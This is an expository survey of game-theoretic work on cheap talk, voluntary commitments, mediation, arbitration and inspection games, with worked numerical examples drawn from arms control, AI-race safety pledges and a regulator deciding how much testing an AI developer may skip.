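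As in Aumann's game, every state wants its rival to hold back, so even states that don't intend to be peaceful have a reason to promise peace. Baliga and Sjöström answer his objection by showing that some states care more about avoiding a mismatch than about getting the other side to lower its guard. These states reveal themselves by saying something unflattering about themselves.

The article also matches the types to historical cases. It treats Britain's proposal to pause warship building before the First World War as a sincere offer from a dove, and Germany's response as that of a hawk. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to respect it. Baliga and Sjöström already knew the outcomes when they chose these cases, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

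### Admitting that one wants a deal

A similar trade-off can make a party honest before it bargains. A party that admits it is keen to reach an agreement encourages the other side to demand more. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that a party may still admit this because doing so also makes serious negotiation more likely.

Suppose A wants an inspection agreement with B. The agreement is worth 10 to A if A is keen and 4 if not, with equal probability. B can demand concessions that transfer 6 from A to B, or milder ones that transfer 3. Preparing for talks reduces B's payoff by either 1 or 5, also with equal probability, and only B knows which.

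If A says it is keen, B expects to gain 6 and negotiates even if its costs are high. If A says it isn't keen, B expects to gain only 3, because an A that really isn't keen would refuse the harsher demand. B then negotiates only if its costs are low, which happens half the time.

If A is keen, it gets 10 − 6 = 4 for certain by admitting it. Hiding it would give A a 50% chance of 10 − 3 = 7, worth 3.5 on average, so A tells the truth. If A is not keen, it would gain nothing by claiming to be, because it would reject B's harsher terms, but telling the truth gives it a 50% chance of gaining 1. Without talk, B could expect at most 3 from either demand, so a B with high costs would never negotiate. Talk therefore produces agreements that would not otherwise happen.

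The keen party is honest only because the other side might not negotiate. If B were certain to negotiate, a keen A would get 7 by hiding its interest and only 4 by admitting it. Every A would then claim not to be keen, so B would learn nothing from the claim.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found such a pattern in millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than other items, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round prices to signal that they will accept less in order to sell faster. A seller could avoid the low offers by asking $198 instead of $200, but Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* notes that round prices are common even among experienced sellers, which fits the theory well. However, sellers chose their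 own prices, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

### Safety pledges in a technology race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses an evolutionary model to study safety pledges between two teams racing to develop a technology. The teams tend to copy strategies that have done better, and occasionally try another at random, rather than working out each other's incentives. The researchers calculate how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

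In each round, a safe team pays 1 and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances at speed 1.5. They share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The winner of a race of about 100 rounds gets a prize of 10,000, which the teams share if they tie. An unsafe team may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained. These numbers give the following average payoffs per round:

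| Risk of disaster | Each team, both safe | Unsafe team against a safe one | Safe team against an unsafe one | Each team, both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 | 107 | 0.6 | 54 |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 0.6 | 31 |
| 75% | 51 | 38 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 0.6 | 8 |

At a risk of 30%, both teams do better if both are unsafe. At 60%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 75%, the payoffs have the same structure as in Aumann's game. Two safe teams do best, but unsafe behaviour still tends to spread because a safe team gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. At 90%, safe behaviour spreads without help. Han and colleagues find that unsafe behaviour spreads to the teams' detriment when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the unsafe team's speed. With s = 1.5, that range is about 33% to 78%.

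A pledge with no penalty for breaking it leaves all these payoffs unchanged. At a risk of 60%, a team that pledges to be safe gets 61 against an honest partner if it breaks its word and 51 if it keeps it. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary pledges work only if someone enforces them.

In this version, a pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and breaking it brings a penalty, so the pledge is a commitment rather than cheap talk. The penalty reduces the offender's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If the honest partner imposes the penalty, it slows down too, by either 0.3 or 1 depending on the scenario. A team that makes no pledge can be unsafe without being punished.

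With these penalties, most teams refuse to pledge and are unsafe when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge with a partner who also pledges, and punish a partner who breaks theirs. At higher risks, most teams are safe without pledging. If punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher too, some teams that pledge and cheat can survive. Penalties from an outside institution give similar results, though a penalty half as large works less well in the middle range.

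The pledge works partly because refusing it is informative. A team willing to pledge acts unsafely when its rival refuses, so the rival cannot exploit it by refusing. Han and colleagues also compare this system with one that punishes all unsafe behaviour. When punishment is severe and easy to impose, punishing all unsafe behaviour makes teams act safely even when the risk is low and both would gain more by acting unsafely. A voluntary pledge avoids this without requiring a regulator to know the risk in advance.

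The results held when the researchers made teams more or less responsive to differences in payoff. Safety was also similar when teams willing to pledge stayed safe even without a partner's pledge. The results depend more on other assumptions. The punisher has to know that its partner broke the pledge, but a company that secretly skipped tests would escape punishment unless someone verified its behaviour. The calculations for pledges also cover only two teams, and in the researchers' earlier work on the race without pledges, the range of risks in which safety spreads by itself disappeared as the number of teams grew.

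The model also counts only the teams' gains and losses, so a disaster destroys the unsafe team's winnings but harms nobody outside the race. At a risk of 30%, two unsafe teams together gain about 6 more per round than two safe ones. If their behaviour caused outsiders an average loss of more than that per round, society would be better off with both teams safe, but a pledge that teams were free to refuse would leave them unsafe.

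## Direct talk, mediation and binding arbitration compared

The safety pledges in the technology race worked only because breaking one brought a penalty. One can measure the value of this binding force by comparing the outcomes of the same dispute under direct talk, mediation and binding arbitration. Goltsman and colleagues did this for the model of the regulator and the developer and found that an arbitrator does much better than a mediator. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) makes the same comparison for two states on the brink of war and finds no difference between the arbitrator and the mediator.

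### A minimum standard as the best arbitration

Only the developer knows how many of the 100 days of tests its system can safely skip, and it wants to skip b days more than that. In negotiation, the two sides talk for as long as they like before the regulator decides. A mediator or arbitrator instead hears from the developer in private and names a number of days, but only the arbitrator's number binds the regulator.

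An arbitrator can reproduce the outcome of any mediation by turning the mediator's recommendations into orders, and a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any direct talk. The regulator therefore does at least as well with mediation as with direct talk, and at least as well with arbitration as with mediation. Goltsman and colleagues calculate the size of these differences when each procedure is designed to give the regulator the best average outcome.

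If an arbitrator asked the developer for the facts and then imposed what the regulator would want, the developer would exaggerate as usual. The best rule gives the developer whatever it asks for, up to a limit of 1 − b. If b is 0.2, the limit is 80 days, so every system gets at least 20 days of tests and the developer decides about the rest. Economists call this delegation.

A developer whose system can skip 30 days will ask for 50. The regulator can work out that the true figure is 30 and would like to permit only that many, but the rule forbids it from cutting the request. If it were allowed to, the developer would ask for more than 50.

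The limit affects only developers whose systems can skip more than 60 days, since the others want to skip fewer than 80. The affected systems can skip 80 days on average, so the regulator would choose 80 for that group anyway. Any other limit would be wrong on average for the developers it affected.

With probability 0.6 the system can skip fewer than 60 days, and the regulator's squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. With probability 0.4 it can skip more, and the average squared error is 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. The regulator's expected loss is therefore 0.0293, compared with 0.0608 after one round of talk. The general formula for the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3.

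The developer gains even more, since it gets exactly what it wants in 60% of cases and its expected loss falls from 0.1008 after one round of talk to 0.0213. It would also gain, though less, if it could bind itself to tell the truth while the regulator stayed free to decide. The regulator would then make no errors, and the developer's loss would be b², or 0.04.

Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that this rule is the best one that doesn't use randomness, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that lotteries would not improve it. Suppose the arbitrator tried to give developers whose systems can skip up to 30 days one day less than they want. To stop them from asking for more, he would have to make larger requests riskier, and every developer above 30 days would also bear the extra risk. The regulator would gain about 0.0012 from the lower figures and lose at least 0.0051 from the risk.

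### Why a mediator should sometimes misreport

A mediator who only passed on what he heard, or left parts of it out, would be useless here, because the developer could do both itself. He can help by adding noise. With b = 0.2, the following rule is one of the best available:

- If the developer says that its system can skip less than 20 days, the mediator recommends 20.
- If it says that the system can skip more, he recommends 60 with probability 15/16 and 20 with probability 1/16.

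The regulator is willing to follow both recommendations. It hears "60" only if the system can skip between 20 and 100 days, and 60 is the average of that range. When it hears "20", there is an 80% chance that the true figure is below 20 (10 on average) and a 20% chance that the mediator has concealed a higher one (60 on average), so the overall average is 20.

The developer has no reason to lie either. If its system can skip exactly 20 days, it wants to skip 40, which is halfway between the two recommendations. Developers whose systems can skip fewer days prefer the recommendation of 20, and those whose systems can skip more prefer 60.

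Without the noise, a regulator who heard "20" would know that the system could skip fewer than 20 days of testing, and would allow it to skip only 10. Developers whose systems could skip just under 20 days want to skip almost 40, so they would rather be allowed 60 than 10, and would lie. For this reason, in a single round of talk, only developers whose systems could skip fewer than 10 days admit that they need a lot of testing. With the noise, this admission hurts a developer less, so more developers make it.

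Blume, Board and Kawamura first described this rule as an unreliable channel rather than as mediation. In their version, the channel sometimes replaces the developer's message with a random one.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better. If the developer has to be willing to tell the truth and the regulator is free to choose, the regulator's expected loss depends on only one thing besides the bias. This is L, the loss of a developer whose system needs every test. The regulator's expected loss is

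(b(1 − b) + L)/3.

With b = 0.2, a developer of this kind wants to skip 20 days. Under babbling it skips 50, so L is 0.3² = 0.09 and the regulator's expected loss is 0.0833. After one round of talk it skips 5, so L is 0.0225 and the regulator's expected loss is 0.0608. The mediator lets it skip exactly 20, so L is zero and the regulator's expected loss is b(1 − b)/3, or 0.0533, the lowest value the formula allows.

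The next table gives the regulator's expected loss for several biases.

| Bias | No information | One round of talk | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

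Two rounds of talk match the best mediator when the bias is at most ⅛. For a bias between ⅛ and ½, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match it. To do so at b = 0.2, the conversation would have to give every developer below 40 days exactly 20. But a developer just below 40 wants almost 60, so it could pose as one with a safer system and be sure of getting between 40 and 70, any of which it prefers to 20. Goltsman and colleagues could not rule out that a conversation with no fixed end would match the mediator.

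If the bias is above ½, even the best arbitrator ignores the developer and imposes 50 days.

The minimum standard also works fairly well when the arbitrator misjudges the bias. If he mistook a bias of 0.05 for one of 0.2, and so set the limit at 80 days instead of 95, the regulator's expected loss would be only 0.0046. A mediator has less room for error, because the regulator will follow his recommendation only if he adds the right amount of noise. These figures all assume squared losses and equally likely states. Kováč and Mylovanov showed that the arbitration result holds more generally, but Goltsman and colleagues could extend their mediation results only to some other distributions.

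### Two states that may be weak or strong

In the model of Hörner and colleagues, two states dispute a territory worth 1, and either can start a war, which would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each state is strong or weak, and only it knows which. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects 90% of what is left (0.72) and the weak one 10% (0.08). Two states of the same kind expect half each (0.4).

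War is wasteful, so there is always a division that both states would prefer to it. But if each state has a 50% chance of being strong, a strong state expects 0.56 from war, the average of 0.72 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. It would therefore refuse an equal split, so that proposal would keep the peace only when both states are weak, which happens 25% of the time. A proposal that gave one state 0.72 and the other 0.28 would keep the peace 50% of the time, because the favoured state would always accept and the other would accept if it was weak.

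Hörner and colleagues first work out what an arbitrator could achieve. Once the states have agreed to arbitration, he hears each one privately and can impose a division or withdraw, in which case they fight. The following rule gives the highest chance of peace:

- If both states say they are weak, he splits the territory equally.
- If only one says it is strong, he gives it 0.72 with probability 5/6 and otherwise withdraws.
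- If both say they are strong, he withdraws.

Peace then holds with probability ⅔. The risk of war keeps weak states honest. A weak state that claimed to be strong would get more from a weak opponent but would always have to fight a strong one, so its expected payoff would be 0.373, the same as if it told the truth.

No state would want to reject this arbitrator's rulings. A strong state that receives 0.72 knows its opponent is weak, and it would get no more by fighting. A weak state would lose by fighting. A mediator can therefore achieve the same result. The two states can also achieve it by themselves if they announce their strength openly and hold a jointly controlled lottery to decide whether to settle.

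The power to bind seems to become useful when strong states are more common. If each state is strong with probability 60%, war is worth 0.528 to a strong state, still more than half. A weak state that bluffs is now more likely to meet a strong opponent, so the arbitrator needs less war to deter bluffing. He settles every dispute between a strong state and a weak one, giving the strong state 0.673. When both states are strong, he imposes an equal split in 31% of cases. Overall, peace holds with probability 75%. But a strong state that receives 0.673 can tell that its opponent is weak, and would rather fight for 0.72.

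A mediator cannot make a strong state accept 0.673, but he can give it that amount on average. When a strong state faces a weak one, he proposes 0.72 for the strong state in 79% of cases and an equal split in the other 21%. He treats two strong states as the arbitrator does, so a strong state offered an equal split doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given how often the mediator proposes an equal split to each kind of pair, the opponent is weak with probability 5/16 and strong with probability 11/16. War would then give the strong state an expected (5 × 0.72 + 11 × 0.4)/16 = 0.5, the same as the equal split, so it accepts. Peace again holds with probability 75%.

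Direct talk cannot achieve this, because a state cannot admit weakness without its opponent finding out. A strong opponent will then accept no less than 0.72, which leaves the weak state with 0.28 instead of an average of 0.327. This makes bluffing more tempting, so two states that both claim to be strong have to fight more often to deter it. They settle in only 13% of cases, and the overall chance of peace falls to 69%.

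| Chance that each state is strong | One proposal, no talk | Open talk | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 40% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a strong state is so likely to meet another strong one that it prefers an equal split to war. With these payoffs, hiding the opponent's strength helps only when the chance that a state is strong is between about 52% and 69%.

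When war is very destructive, the mediator also has to keep weak states uncertain about their opponent's strength. A strong state might pose as weak and attack if an equal split revealed that its opponent was weak. To discourage this, the mediator sometimes proposes an unequal split to two weak states. Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator does as well as an arbitrator in this case too.

### Why binding force matters in only one of the models

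A mediator can only influence what the parties know, but both arbitrators sometimes impose an outcome that a party would reject if it could. The regulator has to let a system skip 50 days when it knows 30 would be right, and the strong state has to accept 0.673 when it knows its opponent is weak.

This is enough for the two states because each can only accept or fight. A strong state gains from an equal split if its opponent is strong (0.5 instead of 0.4 from war) and loses if its opponent is weak (0.5 instead of 0.72). By making the same proposal in both situations, the mediator uses the gain in one to offset the loss in the other. The arbitrator's power is also limited because a strong state can refuse arbitration at the outset. He therefore has to offer it at least the 0.528 it expects from war, and the mediator gives it the same amount.

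The regulator can choose any number of days, and it will always choose its best estimate. A mediator can make that estimate less precise but cannot make the regulator allow more days than it estimates. The arbitrator can make it allow 20 more, which gives most developers enough reason to reveal exactly how much testing their systems need. Binding force is therefore likely to matter more when a safety regulator could revise a ruling whenever it liked than when two governments can only sign a proposed treaty or refuse it.

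### Secrecy and the threat to walk away

The mediator between the two states has to meet each of them privately and keep what he learns to himself. Diplomats call this shuttle diplomacy, and Henry Kissinger made it popular in the Middle East in the early 1970s. A mediator cannot work this way under procedures that forbid secrets. Hörner and colleagues point out, for example, that the World Trade Organization requires that the parties to a dispute see all communications.

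The mediator also has to be willing to end the talks without a settlement. When two strong states have reported their strength to him, he knows that both would prefer an equal split to war. Yet in the example where each state has a 60% chance of being strong, he has to leave two strong states to fight 69% of the time.

If a mediator always arranged a settlement, a weak state could claim to be strong and get whatever a strong state gets. Both kinds would then receive the same share on average, which cannot be more than half. A strong state expects 0.528 from war, so it would refuse. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediators who cannot commit to leaving are no more effective than direct talk, and that no state would agree to an arbitrator with the same limitation.

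In an online appendix, they offer some evidence that real mediators do leave. Kofi Annan, who mediated in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, warned both sides that he would not stay for ever and suspended the talks when they stalled. In a data set of international disputes, after about 42% of failed attempts, mediators did not try again with the same two parties for at least ten years. This shows that mediators often give up, but not that they had committed to doing so beforehand. Annan was also putting pressure on two sides that were stalling, whereas the mediator in the model leaves two sides that would accept a deal.

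Hörner and colleagues assume a neutral mediator with no money to offer and no information of his own. Their proof that mediation has an advantage over direct talk covers only simple conversations, though their simulations suggest that a second round would not help. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested such a mediator with human subjects in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* and found that small departures from the predicted behaviour led to significantly more conflict.

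### When only the costs of war are secret

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) reached the opposite conclusion about mediators. In their model, both sides know how likely each is to win, but neither knows how much the other would suffer from fighting.

In their example, country 1 demands a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. Suppose country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4 and lose 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 would lose either 0.1 or 0.5 by fighting, with equal probability. War is then worth 0.5 to country 2 if its loss is low and 0.1 if it is high. Country 1 can demand 0.5, which country 2 will always accept, or 0.9, which it will accept only if its loss is high. The larger demand brings country 1 an average of 0.6, so it makes that demand and accepts a 50% risk of war.

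Talk would not reduce this risk. Country 2 would keep 0.1 if it admitted to a high cost but could keep 0.5 by claiming a low one, so it has the same reason to lie to country 1 and to a mediator who might pass the information on. If the mediator never passes anything on, country 2 can safely tell the truth, but country 1 learns nothing.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. When each side's only secret is its own costs and either side can reject a settlement and fight, mediation has the same possible outcomes as direct talk. This holds whether the mediator is neutral or biased, and whether the mediator meets the parties openly or in secret. Direct talk does help in some of these games, but adding a mediator brings no further benefit.

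The proof shows how two countries can replace any mediator. Each openly announces its costs and a random number. Together, the two numbers form a jointly controlled lottery, which selects an outcome with the same probabilities the mediator would have used. If either side departs from that outcome, both reject the settlement and go to war. This is an equilibrium because neither can prevent the war alone once it expects the other to reject. But it means the two countries may have to reject a settlement they both prefer to fighting.

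The difference from the model of Hörner and colleagues is what a country learns from its opponent's secret. Learning that the opponent is weak makes war more attractive to a strong state, so a mediator can help by concealing that weakness. But a country would get the same from war whether or not it knew that its opponent's costs were high, so concealing those costs cannot make it more willing to accept a given offer. Negotiations over inspection can involve both kinds of secret, since a government's dislike of foreign inspectors is a cost to itself, while a hidden missile force changes what its rival can expect from a war.

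Fey and Ramsay also looked at real cases. Dixon had earlier studied 688 disputes between states and found that mediation helped to settle them peacefully. When Fey and Ramsay separated the kinds of mediation, they found no significant effect for mediators who only carried information between the parties and had no information source of their own. This result fits their theorem, but third parties choose which disputes to mediate, so the disputes with and without such mediators may have differed in other ways.

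A mediator can do more if the process produces new information. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, assume that the parties don't fully know at first what a settlement is worth to them, and that each gradually and privately finds out as the mediator goes back and forth. In their model, this step-by-step procedure always makes an efficient settlement possible, while one-time mediation does not.

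A mediator may also bring outside information. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war games to argue to both governments that neither would gain from a war. In Fey and Ramsay's example, a neutral mediator who could find out country 2's true cost would prevent the war, because country 1 would believe the mediator and demand only what country 2 would accept.

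## Committing in advance to an inspection plan

An arbitrator helps a regulator and a developer by making the final decision in the regulator's place. An inspector can limit its own choices without a third party by committing to an inspection plan before the other side decides whether to cheat.

### One visit and one chance to cheat

Suppose a government has promised not to build a certain weapon, and an inspector can visit its factory or stay away. A visit to an honest government costs the inspector 1. Catching a violation is worse for the inspector, because it means that the agreement has failed, and missing one is worse still. The table gives the inspector's payoff first:

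| | Government complies | Government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −4, −3 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the two choose at the same moment, neither can settle on one action. A government that expected a visit would comply, an inspector that expected compliance would stay away, and a government that expected no visit would cheat. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random:

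- If the inspector visits with probability p, cheating gives the government (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, on average. Complying gives it 0, so it is indifferent when p is ¼.
- If the government cheats with probability q, the inspector gets −(1 − q) − 4q, or −1 − 3q, by visiting and −10q by staying away. It is indifferent when q is 1/7.

The inspector then expects −10/7, or about −1.43, and the government expects 0.

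Suppose the inspector announces that it will visit with probability 26% and cannot go back on this. Cheating would give the government −0.04 on average, so it complies, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.26. By lowering the announced probability toward ¼, the inspector can bring its expected payoff as close to −¼ as it likes. It visits only slightly more often than before, so nearly all of its gain comes from the government no longer cheating.

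The inspector loses far more by announcing slightly too few visits than by announcing slightly too many. If it announces a 24% chance of a visit, the government cheats and the inspector's expected payoff is −8.56. At 30%, the expected payoff is −0.30. Even if the inspector committed to visiting every time, it would lose only 1, which is less than it loses without any commitment. An inspector that is unsure of the government's payoffs should therefore plan too many visits rather than too few.

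Commitment also lets the inspector benefit from harsher penalties. Suppose the government loses 9 instead of 3 when the inspector catches it cheating. Without commitment, the inspector visits only 10% of the time, but the government still cheats with probability 1/7, because that probability depends only on the inspector's payoffs. The inspector's expected payoff therefore stays at −1.43. With commitment, the inspector can deter cheating by announcing that it will visit with probability just above 10%, for an expected payoff of about −0.10.

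### Why the announcement must bind

Once the government has decided to comply, a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector prefers not to visit. A government that foresees this will cheat. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the announcement is not self-committing. Unless something binds the inspector to its plan, the announcement is cheap talk, and the government goes back to cheating with probability 1/7.

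The government would like to make the first announcement too. If it could commit itself to cheating with a probability just under 1/7, the inspector would stay away, and the government would get almost 1/7 instead of 0. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) assumes that only the inspector can commit in advance. The other party has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word.

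Maschler's work built on Dresher's 1962 inspection game, in which whatever one side gained the other lost. An inspector gains nothing by announcing its plan in such a game. Maschler allowed for outcomes that are bad for both sides, such as a detected violation, so both have a reason to prefer compliance. The idea later spread beyond arms control, and Avenhaus and colleagues list auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance among the uses of inspection games.

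### Inspections that make mistakes

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, modeled inspections that can miss violations. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the model has three possible equilibria, and the inspected party is not certain to comply in any of them. If the inspector commits to an inspection plan first, it can deter violations completely, as long as its chance of detecting one is above a threshold.

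In the example, suppose a visit reveals cheating with probability d, and the inspector loses the usual 10 if a visit misses a violation. Cheating then gives the government 1 − 4dp on average. Deterrence requires p above 1/(4d), which is possible only if d is more than ¼.

| Chance that a visit reveals cheating | Visits needed to deter | Cheating without commitment | Inspector expects without commitment | Inspector expects with commitment |
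|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 14% | −1.43 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| 30% | 83% | 36% | −3.57 | −0.83 |

Commitment is worth more when inspections are less reliable, until they become so unreliable that even constant visits would not deter violations. In this example only the inspector gains from commitment, since the government's expected payoff is 0 either way. Kilgour and Brams use a model with a wider range of costs and benefits, and find advantages for both sides.

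Inspectors can also accuse an honest party by mistake. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) considers inspectors who announce their procedures to the other side in advance but sometimes raise false alarms. It finds that the inspected party still complies under reasonable assumptions. In the example with perfect detection, if 10% of visits to an honest government led to a false accusation that lowered its payoff by 3, honesty would be slightly less attractive, and the inspector would have to visit 27% of the time instead of 25%.

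### A few inspections over many periods

An inspector often has only a few visits to spread over a long time, and the government can count them. Von Stengel (2016) models this situation as a game in *Recursive Inspection Games* and solves it by treating each period as a small game whose payoffs include the value of the rest of the game.

Take three periods, one inspection and a government that wants to cheat at most once. If it succeeds, it gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the government loses 1 and the inspector loses ½. The inspection itself costs nothing, but the inspector has only one. Von Stengel's formulas give the following plan:

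1. In the first period, inspect with probability ¼.
2. If the inspection is still unused in the second period, inspect with probability ⅓.
3. If it is still unused in the third period, inspect for certain.

The inspector therefore visits in the first period with probability ¼, the second with probability ¼ and the third with probability ½. The last period needs the highest probability because a government that has waited until then has no later period in which to act after the inspector has gone.

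This plan leaves the government indifferent about when to cheat. If it cheats at once, it succeeds with probability ¾ and its average payoff is ½. If it waits until the inspector has used up the visit, it can cheat safely whenever the visit falls in the first or second period, and its average payoff is again ½.

The inspector uses the same probabilities whether or not it can commit itself, but the government responds differently:

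| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Government never cheats | 10% | 50% |
| Government cheats and succeeds | 70% | 50% |
| Inspector catches the government | 20% | 0% |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Government's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the inspector commits to the plan in advance, the government complies as long as the inspection is unused, and cheats only when it knows that no inspector can come. At the plan's exact probabilities, the government is indifferent between complying and cheating, as it was at ¼ in the simpler game. Von Stengel notes Maschler's answer that the inspector can make complying the better choice by raising the probability of inspection slightly.

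Here the inspector is tempted to break the plan in a different way, by saving its visit, because an unused inspection continues to deter cheating. But the government would cheat in the first period if it knew that the inspector would always wait until the last.

With three inspections over ten periods and the same payoffs, the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.84 to 0.48 if it can commit to a plan in advance. In von Stengel's general model, the government may cheat several times and gain a different amount each time. For example, it might steal nuclear material in stages and gain the most when it has enough for a bomb. The inspector can use the same plan throughout without knowing how many thefts it has missed. Von Stengel proves that this works only when the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. His model assumes that inspectors never overlook a violation during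 a visit and that the game ends when they find one.

### What can hold an inspector to its plan

Von Stengel imagines the inspector spinning a roulette wheel with known odds to decide whether to visit. If the spin is public, everyone can see when a visit is due. An inspector who spins in private can skip a visit and claim that none was due, and the government will notice only after many periods that visits are too rare.

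The two sides can also use a jointly controlled lottery, in which the inspector visits if both name the same number from 1 to 3. The draw has to come after the government has acted but while a visit can still find traces of a violation. If the government knew the result beforehand, it would comply when a visit was due and cheat otherwise.

A public draw shows whether the inspector has kept its word, but the inspector still needs a reason to make the visits. Repeated play can provide one. Suppose, in the first example, that the government complies for as long as the inspector makes every visit that the draw requires. After one missed visit, both return permanently to the equilibrium without commitment. Skipping a visit raises the inspector's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by about 1.18 in every later period, from −0.25 to −1.43. The inspector will therefore keep to its plan if it values each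 period at least 46% as much as the one before, which may not be true of an inspector who expects to lose office soon.

A treaty can instead fix the number of visits. A quota that only sets a maximum protects the inspected government from too many visits, but it doesn't oblige the inspector to make any. The treaty could make the visits compulsory, or the inspector's own government could pay for them in advance, so that skipping them saves no money.

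Even a compulsory quota has a weakness, because the government knows when the inspector has used it up. With two visits in three periods and the payoffs of von Stengel's game, the government cheats successfully 14% of the time. If the inspector instead visited each period with an independent probability just above ½, the government would never cheat, even though the inspector would make only about 1.5 visits on average. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of visits, with a public random device, instead of a fixed number. The government would then have to accept that the inspector might come in all three periods.

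### When inspection reveals too much

In these models, an honest government loses nothing when inspectors arrive. Suppose that, in the first example, every visit also exposed secrets worth 2 to the government, whether or not it was cheating. The inspector could still deter cheating by visiting just over 25% of the time, but an honest government would lose about 0.5 on average. It would sign only if the rest of the agreement was worth more than that.

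*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or starts a costly conflict, which may be a war or an arms race. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Monitors make A more likely to notice B's arming, but what they learn may also help A in a conflict.

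In an example of the model with invented numbers, the dispute is worth 10 in total, measured from the next period on, and each period is worth 90% of the one before. A conflict gives A 5 and B 3, and destroys the other 2. In each period, B can try to arm, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 20%. If B succeeds, A has to concede 8 to it. If A tolerated these attempts, it would expect only about 4.9, so without an agreement it chooses conflict.

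An agreement has to give A at least 5, so B can get at most 5. Let t be the probability that A notices a failed attempt to arm. If B cheats, it pays 0.1 and has a 20% chance of getting 8. Otherwise, A either notices and starts a conflict, which is worth 3 to B, or fails to notice, and B keeps its 5. On average, B gets

−0.1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (5 − 2t) = 5.5 − 1.6t.

This is no more than 5 if t is at least about 31%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to let inspectors in.

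Suppose the inspectors also discover weaknesses in B's defences, which would shift an amount x from B to A in a conflict. A can then get 5 + x by attacking, so an agreement can give B at most 5 − x. But B could expel the inspectors and start to arm, which would give it −0.1 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9. The security requirement is therefore that x is at most 1.1, because B will reject any agreement in which it is higher.

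An agreement would be possible if inspections detected arming half the time and shifted 1, although t would now have to be at least 44%. If inspections shifted 1.5, no agreement would be possible, however good they were at finding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection did not affect the result of a conflict, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat. They conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so rarely limit their arms. Monitoring could remove that fear if A could also commit not to exploit what its monitors learned, but committing to an inspection plan does not bind A in how it uses that information. In an online appendix, they show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

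The conflict between transparency and security is more severe for some weapons and some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a few large plants. Checking the second might require searching many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also riskier for a secretive state than for one whose press already reports on its economy and armed forces.

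### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it obstructed UN inspectors until the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them because he feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also organized his personal protection, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Almost all the obstructed visits involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A refusal to show evidence reveals much less than it seems to when an honest party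 has its own reasons for secrecy.

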